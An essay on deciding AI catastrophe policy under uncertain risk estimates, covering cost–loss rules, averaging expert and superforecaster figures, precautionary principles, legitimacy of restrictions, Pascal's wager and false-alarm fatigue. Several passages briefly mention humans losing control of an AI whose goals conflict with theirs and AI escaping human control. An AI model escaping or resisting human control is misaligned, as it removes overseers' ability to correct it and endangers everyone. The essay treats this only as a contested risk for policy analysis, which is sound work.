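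An undecided government will usually leave things as they are. It won't adopt the precaution, but if an earlier government had already done so, the same rule would give no reason to scrap it. Two countries with identical evidence and costs could therefore follow opposite policies indefinitely. Defenders of the rule can reply that the evidence doesn't settle the matter, and that using a single number would only hide this.

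Another rule is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost under the worst probability in the set. Buying costs $15 billion whichever estimate is right, while not buying has an expected cost of up to $30 billion, so the government buys. The objection is that the lower estimate doesn't affect the decision. The government would pay up to $30 billion for this precaution even if it had a hundred estimates of 0.38% and only one of 3%.

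A compromise is to minimise the largest possible regret, meaning the extra expected cost of making the wrong choice. The regret from buying is $11.2 billion if 0.38% is right, and the regret from not buying is $15 billion if 3% is right, so the government buys. With two estimates, this rule always leads to the same decision as using their arithmetic mean. With more than two, only the highest and lowest affect the decision.

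All of these rules depend on which estimates belong in the set. If the government included every answer from the XPT's participants, the set would run from practically zero to near certainty. Hardly any precaution would be better than doing nothing at every estimate, and guarding against the highest estimate would justify nearly any precaution that cost less than the loss.

Ranges are also harder to test than single probabilities. Earlier theorems show that no ordinary scoring rule always gives forecasters an incentive to report their full range honestly. Singh and colleagues propose that the decision-maker tell the forecaster which rules it might use to act on the range, such as averaging or guarding against the worst case, and how likely it is to use each. A rule drawn at random then determines the score. This gives forecasters a reason to report honestly, but no one can score the forecasts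 until the outcomes are known.

### Precaution without a probability

Precautionary principles replace the probability with a plausible account of how serious harm could happen. Under the best-known version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures".

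Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) extend the principle to human extinction from AI in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. They describe how people could lose control of a system whose goals conflict with their own, and argue that the alarm among leading experts is enough for the principle to apply. They conclude that international law requires states to regulate the danger, partly because the right to life obliges governments to protect people.

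The legal status of the precautionary principle is unsettled. In 2006, a World Trade Organization panel found no authoritative court decision that recognised the principle as general law. In 2011, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a trend towards making the precautionary approach part of customary law. Some scholars think the principle applies only to the environment.

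In the worked case, the account of the danger is the same whether the probability is 0.38% or 3%, so the principle supports action either way. But the word "cost-effective" makes the probability matter again. A $15 billion precaution is cost-effective at 3% but not at 0.38%, and the principle gives no method for deciding which probability to use.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects more broadly that the principle can forbid both action and inaction, because each carries risk. Phillips-Robins gives the example of AI, which might cure terrible diseases or destroy humanity. Phillips-Robins also describes a drug that would probably save thousands of lives but has a 0.001% chance of a serious long-term defect that the trials missed. A regulator who looked only at the worst possible outcome would have to reject the drug.

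Judging options only by their worst outcome can even rule out precautions. Most AI precautions would reduce the risk of catastrophe without eliminating it. With such a precaution, the worst outcome is a catastrophe after the government has paid for the precaution, which is slightly worse than a catastrophe alone.

Defenders can avoid such results by requiring the danger to be plausible enough. Phillips-Robins replies that setting this threshold requires probabilities, because a 0.01% risk might be acceptable for a nuclear plant accident while a 0.001% risk of a new pathogen escaping from a laboratory might not. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) finds the same difficulty in deciding when to protect AI systems that might be able to suffer.

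The precautionary principle is more useful for answering people who demand proof of danger before acting than for deciding how much a government should spend on protection. Demanding proof amounts to acting only when the probability of harm is near 100%. Under the cost–loss rule, that threshold is too high unless protection costs nearly as much as the loss it would prevent.

### Measures that help at every estimate

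Robust choice means choosing policies that are worthwhile whichever estimate is right. Narayanan and Kapoor defend this approach in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that AI will change society gradually, as earlier technologies did. They want governments to prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, if that view is wrong. Their examples include early warning systems, duties to report harmful incidents, whistleblower protections and more research on AI risks. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they call this approach resilience and contrast it with "the false comfort of prediction".

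Sarma and colleagues similarly suggest that governments could prepare for several possible AI futures without first agreeing on how likely each one is, as defence planners do for a crisis over Taiwan. Preparing for the harder futures often produces tools that are useful in the easier ones.

The $15 billion precaution isn't robust, because it loses $11.2 billion on average if the 0.38% estimate is right. Suppose the government finds a smaller programme that costs $300 million and prevents a tenth of the loss. Its break-even probability is 0.3%, so it is worthwhile at both estimates. But if the 3% estimate is right, the programme saves only $2.7 billion on average after its cost, compared with $15 billion for the full precaution, and it leaves nine-tenths of the danger in place. Considering only policies that are worthwhile at every estimate can therefore leave people badly exposed.

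In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor set a stricter standard, that policies should be helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. Better screening of synthetic DNA orders might meet this standard, because it guards against bioterrorism with or without AI. If a policy's benefits outweigh its cost even without any reduction in AI risk, its break-even probability is zero and nobody needs a forecast of AI catastrophe to support it.

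Other policies help in one future but do harm in another. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, encouraging companies to release open models, which anyone can download, would make society more resilient if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend cautiously pursuing such policies for now. That may be right, but it isn't a robust choice, because it depends on the dangerous future being unlikely enough.

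The next table shows where the rules disagree, for a precaution that prevents the whole loss.

| Break-even probability | Arithmetic mean (1.69%) | Geometric mean of odds (1.07%) | Better at every estimate | Guard against the highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Buy | Buy | Buy | Buy |
| 1% | Buy | Buy | Undecided | Buy |
| 1.5% | Buy | Don't buy | Undecided | Buy |
| 2% | Don't buy | Don't buy | Undecided | Buy |
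| 5% | Don't buy | Don't buy | Don't buy | Don't buy |

### What an answer would be worth

Suppose the government could learn which estimate is right before it had to act. Half the time it would learn that the risk is 0.38%, skip the precaution and face an average loss of $3.8 billion. The other half it would learn that the risk is 3% and pay $15 billion for the precaution. Its average cost would be $9.4 billion, compared with $15 billion if it bought the precaution without knowing. Learning which estimate is right is therefore worth $5.6 billion, or 37% of the precaution's cost.

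Real research would be less conclusive. A study with an 80% chance of pointing to the right estimate would be worth about $3 billion, and one with a 60% chance about $360 million. A study with a 55% chance would be worth nothing, because the government would buy the precaution whatever the result. Even a conclusive answer would be worth nothing if the break-even probability were below 0.38% or above 3%.

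These values assume that the government acts on the arithmetic mean. A government that guards against the highest estimate would see no value in the answer, because its worst case is $15 billion whether or not it has the answer. This is a reason not to guard against the highest estimate when research is possible.

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay recommends counting better evidence as a benefit of any AI policy. This benefit can favour either side of a dispute. For example, open models make it easier for outside researchers to study the risks, while closed models may make it easier to monitor how people use the models.

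However, nobody has found a study that would come close to settling the question. Answers to even the best short-range questions from the adversarial collaboration between concerned and sceptical forecasters would have left most of their disagreement unresolved.

### Why coercive policies need better grounds

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the first step of the worked case. They argue that neither 0.38% nor 3% justifies a government restricting what people may do, because a sceptic would not have to accept the basis for either number.

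Forecasters can base a probability on past cases. Car insurers use records of similar drivers, and their estimates might change by 20% depending on which records they choose, but that is accurate enough for setting prices. To estimate the probability of extinction from AI, people have proposed comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether people can build a superintelligence or would lose control of it.

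A probability can also follow from a reliable theory, as poker odds follow from the contents of the deck. No such theory exists for AI. Some researchers have used comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need, but even a correct estimate wouldn't show whether people could control such an AI.

The remaining basis for a forecast is the forecaster's judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons that XPT participants gave for their numbers and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer. A long enough record on similar questions could justify trusting a forecaster who gives no reasons, but nobody has such a record on extinction.

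Narayanan and Kapoor also argue, on grounds of legitimacy, that the state in a liberal democracy should not restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They say the state owes an explanation to those a restriction would harm, such as companies and researchers who would lose access to open models, so the burden of proof falls on whoever proposes the restriction. They don't object to companies using these forecasts for their own decisions, or to governments using forecasts of more measurable things such as economic effects.

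The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* describes three features that make a policy harder to justify: acting on anticipated harm, restricting people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypassing the normal process of making law. A ban on open models would have at least the first two, while a grant for safety research would have at most the first. The paper acknowledges that its alternative needs many public bodies to work together, which the American government does badly.

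The probabilities assigned to AI risk largely lack a foundation, because there is no base rate and forecasters' estimates differ enormously. But the lack of a well-founded probability doesn't by itself rule out government restrictions. Governments restrict the spread of nuclear materials although nobody has measured the probability of nuclear war. The comparison is imperfect, because everyone accepts that nuclear weapons can destroy cities, whereas people still dispute whether AI could escape human control. Still, it suggests that agreement about how the harm would happen can sometimes make up for a missing probability.

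### Does refusing a number imply one?

Phillips-Robins answers such doubts with an argument from the economist Milton Friedman. People who say that nobody can put a probability on a terrorist attack on the New York subway tomorrow still take the subway to work, so they must regard the chance as very small. Policymakers are in the same position, because doing nothing is also a choice. A government that turns down the $15 billion precaution is acting as if the risk were below 1.5%.

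That conclusion holds only if the government accepts the other numbers. It might think the risk is 5% but that the precaution would remove only a tenth of it, which raises the break-even probability to 15%. It might also think the restriction would do damage that the $15 billion leaves out. A single decision therefore limits which combinations of these judgements the government could hold, but doesn't reveal the probability it assigns.

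Comparing a government's decisions can show whether they are consistent. Suppose two precautions would each completely prevent the same loss. The government buys the one with a break-even probability of 2% but rejects the one at 1%. No single probability of catastrophe can explain both choices. The government could have had the same protection for half the price, unless the cheaper precaution has some other drawback.

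The argument is weaker as a reply to the point about legitimacy. Friedman's subway passengers risk only their own lives and don't have to justify their estimate to anyone, whereas a minister who bans open models imposes a burden on other people. Every choice implies some belief about the risk, but that doesn't mean those people should accept the minister's belief.

Narayanan and Kapoor say it is unclear how to quantify the cost of violating such a principle, but a government can at least work out how large that cost would have to be to change the decision. At the arithmetic mean of 1.69%, buying the precaution saves $1.9 billion on average, so it would no longer be worthwhile if it did more than $1.9 billion of additional harm to freedom. At an estimate of 3%, the limit would be $15 billion. People who think that freedom shouldn't have a price will reject this calculation, but they can still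 see from it how much the choice of estimate matters.

### Doubt on both sides

Narayanan and Kapoor also write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. A reader responded that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary.

This reply is correct about the word "unnecessary". It also applies to the claim that restrictions would increase the risk, because that claim usually depends on how large the risk already is. For example, a restriction that removes a tenth of the existing risk and adds 0.1 percentage points of new risk increases the total only if the existing risk is below 1%. Anyone confident that this restriction increases the total risk must also be confident that the superforecasters are closer to the truth than the experts.

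Narayanan and Kapoor could avoid this dependence by showing that a restriction removes no risk at all. They argue that limits on who may build powerful AI are close to unenforceable, because the necessary knowledge is already widespread and open models are only months behind the best closed ones. They add that if everyone relied on a few companies' models, one flaw could affect everybody. These are reasons to expect a small benefit and a real side effect, but they don't show that the benefit is zero, and an enforceable restriction might do better.

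This reply doesn't refute the case for an asymmetric burden of proof, which concerns who owes whom a justification rather than which estimate is right. But the appeal to legitimacy can favour restriction too. If the experts are right, companies are exposing everyone to a 3% chance of death, and most people never agreed to it. They could reasonably reject a policy of leaving the companies alone. Druzin and colleagues rely on a similar idea when they derive a duty to regulate from the right to life. The principle that governments need good reasons for coercion therefore doesn't determine whether doubt about the forecast should count for or against restriction.

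Another reader raised a problem with putting these forecasts into the cost–loss rule. The probability in the rule should be the risk without the precaution, but forecasters usually estimate what will actually happen, including what governments will do. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is 3% without a certain precaution and 0.2% with it, and is 94% sure that governments will adopt it. The forecast is then about 0.37%. A government that skipped the precaution because of this low number would raise the risk to 3%.

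### The missing base rate

The cost–loss model doesn't determine which of these rules to use, but it makes any policy easier to question. Critics can ask supporters of the $15 billion precaution why they think the risk is above 1.5%, and can ask opponents whether they think the risk is lower, the precaution less effective or the cost higher. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that officials turn experts' vague fears into precise numbers and then back into vague fears. Stating the break-even probability guards against this by showing which differences between the numbers would change the decision.

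The model's best-known result is less helpful when a forecast's skill is unknown. The shopkeeper could profit from flood warnings that were mostly false, but only a count of past floods could show that following them was cheaper than always protecting or never protecting. Relying on the guarantee for calibrated forecasts also requires a record of outcomes, because nothing else can show that the forecasts are calibrated.

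With AI, forecasters disagree about the base rate. If it is 0.38%, never buying the precaution is the cheaper fixed policy, and a government that acts on the 1.69% average wastes $11.2 billion. If it is 3%, always buying is cheaper, and acting on the average is the right decision. Nobody can show that following the forecasts improves on the cheaper fixed policy without knowing which policy that is.

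## Very rare events and decisions made only once

The cost–loss rule compares average expenses, which suits an engineer who decides every night whether to salt the roads. It may suit AI risk less well, because an AI catastrophe may be far rarer than a frost, and a society that loses everything has no later decisions over which to average the loss.

### Warnings of rarer and rarer events

Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, works out how the value of yes/no warnings changes as the event becomes rarer. When a user's cost–loss ratio, r, is above the base rate, s, following the warnings is cheaper than never protecting only if

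H/F > [r/(1 − r)] × [(1 − s)/s]

This is also the condition for relative value to be positive. If r is fixed while s falls towards zero, the right-hand side grows without limit, so the forecasters have to get ever better at telling dangerous days from safe ones.

The town's flood warnings multiply the odds of a flood by seven, which raises the probability from 2% to 12.5%. If floods came on only 0.02% of days, the same warning would raise the probability to 0.14%, and a shopkeeper with a cost–loss ratio of 2% should ignore it.

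Stephenson concludes that warnings of vanishingly rare events can lower expected losses only if forecasters issue them much less often than the events occur. For warnings to lower expected losses, the number issued per event must be below H/r, the hit rate divided by the cost–loss ratio. With a hit rate of 0.7 and a ratio of 0.02, that allows almost 35 warnings per event. The limit drops below one warning per event only if the hit rate falls below the ratio. Stephenson's conclusion therefore also assumes that the hit rate collapses as events become rarer, which Stephenson expects because forecasts of the most extreme weather typically lose their connection with what happens. With a hit rate of 0.001 and the same ratio, the limit is one warning for every 20 events.

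The other assumption is that C/L can't shrink without limit, because no loss is infinite. The next table shows how much this assumption matters as floods become rarer, with the shopkeeper's £2,000 cost of protection and the town's hit and false alarm rates held fixed. In one case the loss from a flood stays at £100,000. In the other it grows just enough to keep C/L equal to the base rate.

| Base rate | V if the loss stays at £100,000 | V if the loss grows | Loss in the second case |
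|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.60 | 0.60 | £100,000 |
| 0.2% | −0.32 | 0.60 | £1 million |
| 0.02% | −9.5 | 0.60 | £10 million |

As events become rarer, a weak forecast therefore keeps its value only if C/L falls roughly in proportion to the base rate and the forecasters' hit rate does not drop.

Weather losses sometimes grow like this, since a once-in-a-century flood usually does more damage than an annual one. But the loss from human extinction is the same whether its probability is one in a million or one in ten, so L doesn't rise as the probability falls. People who agree about how bad extinction would be but disagree about how likely it is are in the table's first case, and a weak warning is worth less to those who think extinction is less likely.

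Such warnings would still lose their value only if the probability were quite low. Spending 1% of American GDP for ten years had a cost–loss ratio of about 0.083%. If that programme removed the whole risk and the warnings were as good as the town's, following them would be cheaper than never protecting as long as the base rate was above about 0.012%. If the programme removed only a hundredth of the risk, the base rate would have to be above 1.3%, which is between the XPT medians for 2100. Nobody knows whether a warning about AI could be as good as the town's. Even if the loss is bounded, though, a cheap enough precaution can have a tiny cost–loss ratio.

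### Paying to avoid the worst totals

Some users care more about avoiding a ruinous loss than about keeping their average expense low. Stephenson's example is a 30-day month with a base rate of 1/30 and a cost–loss ratio of 1/10. The forecasters can catch more events only by raising more false alarms. At every warning threshold, the odds of a warning before an event are ten times the odds of a warning before a non-event.

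The false alarm rate that gives the lowest average loss is 0.08. Stephenson then looks for the rate that minimises the loss a user would exceed in only one month out of a hundred, and it is 0.23. With a loss of £100,000 and a protection cost of £10,000, the formulas give these results:

| Policy | Hit rate | Average monthly bill | Chance of two or more unprotected events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never protect | 0 | £100,000 | 26% |
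| Warnings with F = 0.08 | 0.47 | £81,000 | 10% |
| Warnings with F = 0.23 | 0.75 | £99,000 | 3% |
| Always protect | 1 | £300,000 | 0% |

At the higher false alarm rate, the user saves almost nothing on average but is much less likely to have a terrible month. The figure of 0.23 comes from a normal approximation, which is rough when events average only one a month, so the direction of the effect is more dependable than the number. As events become rarer, the variation in losses grows relative to the average, so someone who fears the worst months should accept more false alarms than the average alone would justify.

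### Expected utility without repetition

Decision theorists usually replace money with utility, a number for how good or bad an outcome is, and recommend the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. One justification is that, by the law of large numbers, the average result of many similar and independent gambles is very likely to be close to the expected one. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* points out that people make many important decisions only once or a few times, and it is unclear why a long run that never happens should matter to them.

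Rare losses take a very long time to average out. By Stephenson's formulas, it takes about 100 events before an unprotected user's total loss is typically within 10% of its expected value. If a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each century, 100 of them would take a million years on average. A government can partly address this by treating its decisions about floods, epidemics and reactors as one long series in which good and bad luck even out. That works only for losses the country survives, because after extinction there are no later gains to offset the loss.

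Other arguments don't need repetition. In *On expected utility, part 2*, Joe Carlsmith compares saving one life for certain with a 1% chance of saving 1,000, and defends the gamble in three ways:

- Suppose you are indifferent between saving any number of people for certain and tossing a coin to save twice as many or nobody. Seven tosses in a row turn one certain life into a 0.8% chance of saving 128. A 1% chance of saving 1,000 is better than that, so it is also better than one certain life.
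- Suppose an urn holds 100 numbered balls, and drawing ball 1 saves all 1,000 people. It makes no difference if Bob's rescue depends on ball 2 instead, which is equally likely. Moving the others in the same way leaves ten people on each ball, which means saving ten people for certain.
- If 1,000 people are drowning and the one certain rescue would go to a random person, each of them has a 0.1% chance of survival under the safe option and a 1% chance under the gamble. All of them would want the gamble.

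The urn argument assumes that each life has the same value no matter who else lives or dies. People who think extinction is worse than the sum of the deaths it would cause reject that assumption, but their view strengthens the case for precaution.

Theorems by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and later by Leonard Savage, show that anyone whose preferences obey certain rules of consistency chooses as if maximising expected utility, even in a single decision. One such rule forbids preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Critics deny that a rational person must obey all the rules.

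Expected utility also allows for losses that hurt more than their size in money suggests. Suppose a family owns £100,000 and has a 1% chance of losing £90,000. The expected loss is £900. If each halving of the family's wealth is equally bad for them (logarithmic utility), they should pay up to about £2,280 to remove the risk. At that price C/L is 2.5%, so under the cost–loss rule the family should pay only if the probability of the loss is above 2.5%, but for them paying breaks even at 1%. Because the rule counts only money, it can set the threshold too high for losses that would ruin the user.

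### Giving more weight to bad outcomes

Some philosophers think a person may reasonably be more cautious than expected utility allows. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew, 2022) describes a birdwatcher, Sheila, who enjoys every new species equally. She can visit a nature reserve where she is certain to see 49 new species, or another where she has a 50% chance of seeing 100 and a 50% chance of seeing none. Expected utility favours the second reserve, by 50 to 49, but choosing the first seems sensible.

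Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility permits Sheila's choice. It starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement multiplied by a reduced probability of getting it. Pettigrew's version raises the probability to a power k, which is above 1 for cautious people. With k = 1.5, a 50% chance counts as about 35%.

In the cost–loss problem, this rule changes the break-even probability from r to 1 − (1 − r)^(1/k), which is close to r/k when r is small. For the $15 billion precaution with a break-even probability of 1.5%, k = 1.5 lowers the threshold to 1.0%. A government that used the geometric mean of the two XPT estimates, 1.07%, would then buy the precaution it previously rejected. To justify buying it at the superforecasters' 0.38%, k would have to be about 4, and someone that cautious would prefer the certainty of seeing seven new birds to a 50% chance of seeing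 100.

A government also has to decide whose attitude to risk to use. Pettigrew imagines eight roped climbers who agree on how much reaching the summit is worth and how bad an injury would be. Five would take a dangerous route and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, because the more cautious members deserve extra weight when a decision could seriously harm everyone. But Pettigrew doesn't give cautious people a veto, and accepts that a government may build nuclear power stations even though some reasonable people would never take the risk.

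Caution doesn't always favour preventing extinction, because some futures could be worse than extinction. Pettigrew supposes a one-in-100,000 chance of a billion very happy years for humanity and a one-in-10-million chance of a billion years of misery. The happy future is as good as the miserable one is bad, so expected utility strongly favours keeping humanity alive. With k = 1.5, the chance of the happy future counts as about one in 32 million and the chance of the miserable one as about one in 7 million. The miserable future then outweighs the happy one, and the rule recommends hastening a painless extinction.

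Pettigrew leaves open whether to accept this conclusion or to reject the values behind it. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* replies that even a very cautious person might do better to try to prevent the miserable future directly. For AI policy, then, risk aversion supports a precaution against extinction only if the precaution doesn't make an even worse outcome more likely.

### Pascal's wager

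Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that people should believe in God however unlikely God's existence is, because the possible reward is infinite. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor see the same reasoning in arguments about AI. By this reasoning, extinction is so bad, because it would prevent all future lives, that preventing it should always be everyone's top priority, almost regardless of its probability.

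Pettigrew's long happy future contains 10^19 years of life, so a one-in-a-million-billion chance of securing it would be worth 10,000 years of life on average, more than saving a hundred young children. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) lowers the probability to 10^−30 and observes that even hardened utilitarians may find the result troubling. In a related puzzle, Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands your wallet in return for an astronomically large reward. Even if you don't believe the stranger, a large enough promised reward can give handing over the wallet the higher expected value.

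It is hard to reject such gambles without also rejecting sensible ones. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describe a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, and each further trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the person has less than one chance in 10^21 of living beyond that night.

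Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory must either accept bets like the final one, at some point refuse an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny extra risk, or deny that A must be better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C.

### Limiting the value or ignoring the probability

A person who holds that utility has an upper limit can refuse the devil's later trades, because once a life is long enough, making it ten times longer adds almost no utility. For catastrophes, the limit would be on how bad an outcome can be. Phillips-Robins argues that extinction sets this limit, and that treating extinction as infinitely bad is implausible, since people accept some risk of their own deaths in exchange for other things.

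If the possible loss has no upper limit, the expected loss can be infinite. The economist Martin Weitzman showed this for climate change under common assumptions about risk aversion, when extreme warming is unlikely but not unlikely enough to offset the harm it would do. Under these conditions, society should give up nearly all its income to prevent extreme warming. Setting a limit makes the expected loss finite, but the recommended spending can depend heavily on the limit chosen.

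The legal scholar Richard Posner's minimum estimate for the cost of extinction is $600 trillion. If losses were capped at that amount, removing a one-in-a-trillion risk would be worth only $600. But a $15 billion precaution that prevented the whole loss would break even at a probability of one in 40,000. A cap can therefore block arguments like Pascal's wager, which rely on tiny probabilities of unlimited losses, without weakening the case for precautions against a 1% risk.

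Bounded utility also has odd consequences. If the total value of all lives has an upper limit, and many wonderful lives have already existed in distant galaxies, then saving people on Earth might add almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas find this hard to believe, as does Wilkinson. Wilkinson argues in *In defence of fanaticism* that people who reject long shots (tiny chances of enormous value) must let their choices depend on remote events such as those in ancient Egypt, and concludes that accepting long shots is more plausible.

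Another reply is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. American regulators sometimes do this, and Phillips-Robins notes that the Supreme Court has allowed them to round some small, uncertain risks of disaster down to zero. But almost any risk is small if you divide it into small enough parts. Gregory Lewis, in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, estimates that crossing a British road without looking carries about an eight-in-a-million risk of injury. A person with a threshold of one in 100,000 would never look, and over 70 years of daily crossings would have nearly a one-in-five chance of injury. Likewise, a government that ignored anything below 0.1% a year would ignore an AI risk of 0.03% a year, which adds up to 3% over a century.

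Beckstead and Thomas suggest a more careful version that ignores the extreme ends of the whole range of outcomes, except to break ties. This avoids some of the problems with describing outcomes too finely, but they still find it too timid.

The remaining replies keep expected utility and question the numbers in the example. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) proposes a "many muggers" response, modelled on the old objection that Pascal overlooked other possible gods. A precaution with one chance in a trillion of saving the world may have a similar chance of ending it in some unforeseen way. This reply is much weaker when the chance of saving the world is 1%, because an equally high chance of ending it is unlikely to go unnoticed.

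Phillips-Robins adds that claims of larger benefits usually deserve less belief. A claim that a policy would save ten lives may be plausible, but a claim of billions suggests a mistake in the evaluation. If the probability falls faster than the claimed benefit grows, a larger claim has a lower expected value. This reply also applies to AI forecasts, but someone still has to judge how far to lower the estimate.

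### Which AI estimates are small enough?

Lewis proposes one in a million as a cautious dividing line. At or above that level, people routinely take precautions that nobody compares to Pascal's wager. For example, pilots train for engine failures, although these cause a fatal crash on fewer than one airline flight in a million. Lewis doesn't claim that smaller risks should be ignored. A reader of the essay added that even a one-in-a-trillion chance can be a good reason to act if the estimate is based on good evidence, such as long astronomical records of asteroids.

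The relevant probability is the chance that the precaution prevents a catastrophe. As *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* argues, a high risk of catastrophe is not enough to justify a plan that has almost no chance of preventing it. The table applies this to a programme that removes a hundredth of the risk.

| Median estimate of extinction from AI | Risk | Chance that the programme prevents it |
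|---|---|---|
| XPT's AI experts, by 2100 | 3% | 1 in 3,300 |
| XPT's superforecasters, by 2100 | 0.38% | 1 in 26,000 |
| XPT's AI experts, by 2030 | 0.02% | 1 in 500,000 |
| XPT's superforecasters, by 2030 | 0.0001% | 1 in 100 million |
| College graduates answering "1 in X" | 1 in 30 million | 1 in 3 billion |

The two estimates at the centre of the policy dispute, 3% and 0.38%, are far above Lewis's line even for this weak programme. Someone who rejects them as guesswork may be right, but that objection is about the evidence rather than the size of the probabilities. One researcher's or donor's share of the programme could easily fall below the line, as a single vote in a large election does, but few people think that makes voting absurd. A government chooses the programme as a whole, so it should use the probability for the whole programme.

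The comparison with Pascal fits the last two rows much better. If the risk is one in 30 million and the loss counts only Americans alive today, even the cheap reporting laws aren't worth $1 billion. They would have to lower the probability by one in 2.2 million, which is more than the entire risk. Supporters who accepted that estimate could still appeal to the huge number of people who might live in the future, but their case would then depend on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss.

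## False alarms, waiting and action in stages

Under the cost–loss rule, people should act whenever a warning's probability exceeds their C/L, even if most earlier warnings proved false, but real people may lose patience. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, use Aesop's fable to work out what a forecaster should do about this. Suppose six villagers each give up an hour's work worth $10 when the shepherd boy calls, and a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each. C is $60 and L is $600, so the boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. As many as nine in ten of his alarms could be false, and the villagers in the fable stop coming after two or three false alarms.

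### The best threshold when people lose patience

In Roulston and Smith's model, the forecaster warns whenever the probability exceeds a threshold w, and a share q of people act on the warning. The forecasts are calibrated, and every probability from 0 to 1 is equally common, so the event happens half the time. With r for C/L, the average expense as a fraction of L is:

1/2 + q × r × (1 − w) − q × (1 − w²)/2

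The 1/2 is the loss if nobody ever protects. The middle term is the cost of protecting after warnings, and the last is the loss that this protection prevents.

If q is the same at every threshold, the expense is lowest when w equals r, which is the ordinary rule. But suppose q equals w, so that 90% of people heed a forecaster who warns only above 90%, and 10% heed one who warns above 10%. The best threshold is then [2r + √(4r² − 6r + 3)]/3. When protection is very cheap, r is close to zero and the threshold is about 58%.

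The next table shows why, for protection that costs nothing.

| Warning threshold | Events that follow a warning | People who act | Losses prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Nearly all | 1% | 1% |
| 30% | 91% | 30% | 27% |
| 58% | 67% | 58% | 38% |
| 90% | 19% | 90% | 17% |

Roulston and Smith also model a milder intolerance of false alarms by setting q to w raised to a power λ. When protection is free, the best threshold is √(λ/(2 + λ)). For a λ of 0.2, this is 30%, and the threshold is almost the same when C/L is 0.01. About 79% of people heed warnings at that threshold, compared with 40% at a 1% threshold. Raising the threshold from 1% to 30% cuts the average expense by just over half.

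Britain's Met Office used a threshold of 60% for its early warnings of severe weather, close to the model's 58%. This is weaker support for 60% than it seems, because the 58% is for an event that happens half the time, and severe weather is rarer. When Roulston and Smith make high probabilities rare, a forecaster who waits for 60% hardly ever issues a warning. That threshold is then best only for people who are very intolerant of false alarms, and using it instead of C/L saves less than 5%.

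The town's flood service would face the same problem. Of its 112 warnings per 1,000 days, 12 came on days with a 50% chance of a flood, and six floods followed. Compared with never protecting, a shopkeeper would save £576,000 by heeding only those 12 warnings and £1,176,000 by heeding all 112. Even if every shopkeeper heeded the 12 warnings when they were the only ones issued, the service should switch to issuing only those if fewer than 49% of shopkeepers would heed all 112, and otherwise keep issuing them all.

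Like Wilks, Roulston and Smith want forecasters to publish probabilities, because a forecaster who issues a plain yes/no warning has to guess users' tolerance for false alarms as well as their costs. They don't recommend that forecasters adjust the probabilities themselves.

### Do false alarms really put people off?

About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, so researchers have looked for the effect in tornado data. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared casualties across the United States from 1986 to 2004. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher false alarm ratio. A one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%. But casualty figures don't show what people did when they heard the warning.

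Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, surveyed 804 people by telephone within a month of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings. Their results imply that each ten-point rise in a county's false alarm ratio lowered the odds of taking any protective action by about 18%, and the odds of sheltering instead of doing nothing by about 39%. But only 11% of the people they tried to reach took part and, oddly, people's own impressions of the false alarm ratio didn't predict what they did. About 65% rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale of frequency, although more than half of the warnings were false in most areas. If people don't notice the false alarms, something else about counties with high false alarm ratios may explain their behaviour.

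A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such effect in an online survey of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. The false alarm ratio in a respondent's county did not predict whether they took protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to act. However, the ratio in respondents' counties averaged about 87%, so few respondents had experienced accurate warnings. In Japan, *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions* also found no significant effect among 419 people who lived through a heavy-rain warning in 2023.

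People can also tire of warnings that are accurate. Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023), in *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, studied more than 3,000 air-raid alerts sent to Ukrainians' phones. An earlier version, *Civil Response to Government Alerts Declines During Russian Invasion of Ukraine*, estimates that people's response to the alerts prevented 35% to 45% of casualties. People responded less over time, and the accuracy of the alerts did not explain the decline. If they had kept responding as they did at first, a further 8% to 15% of the later casualties could have been avoided.

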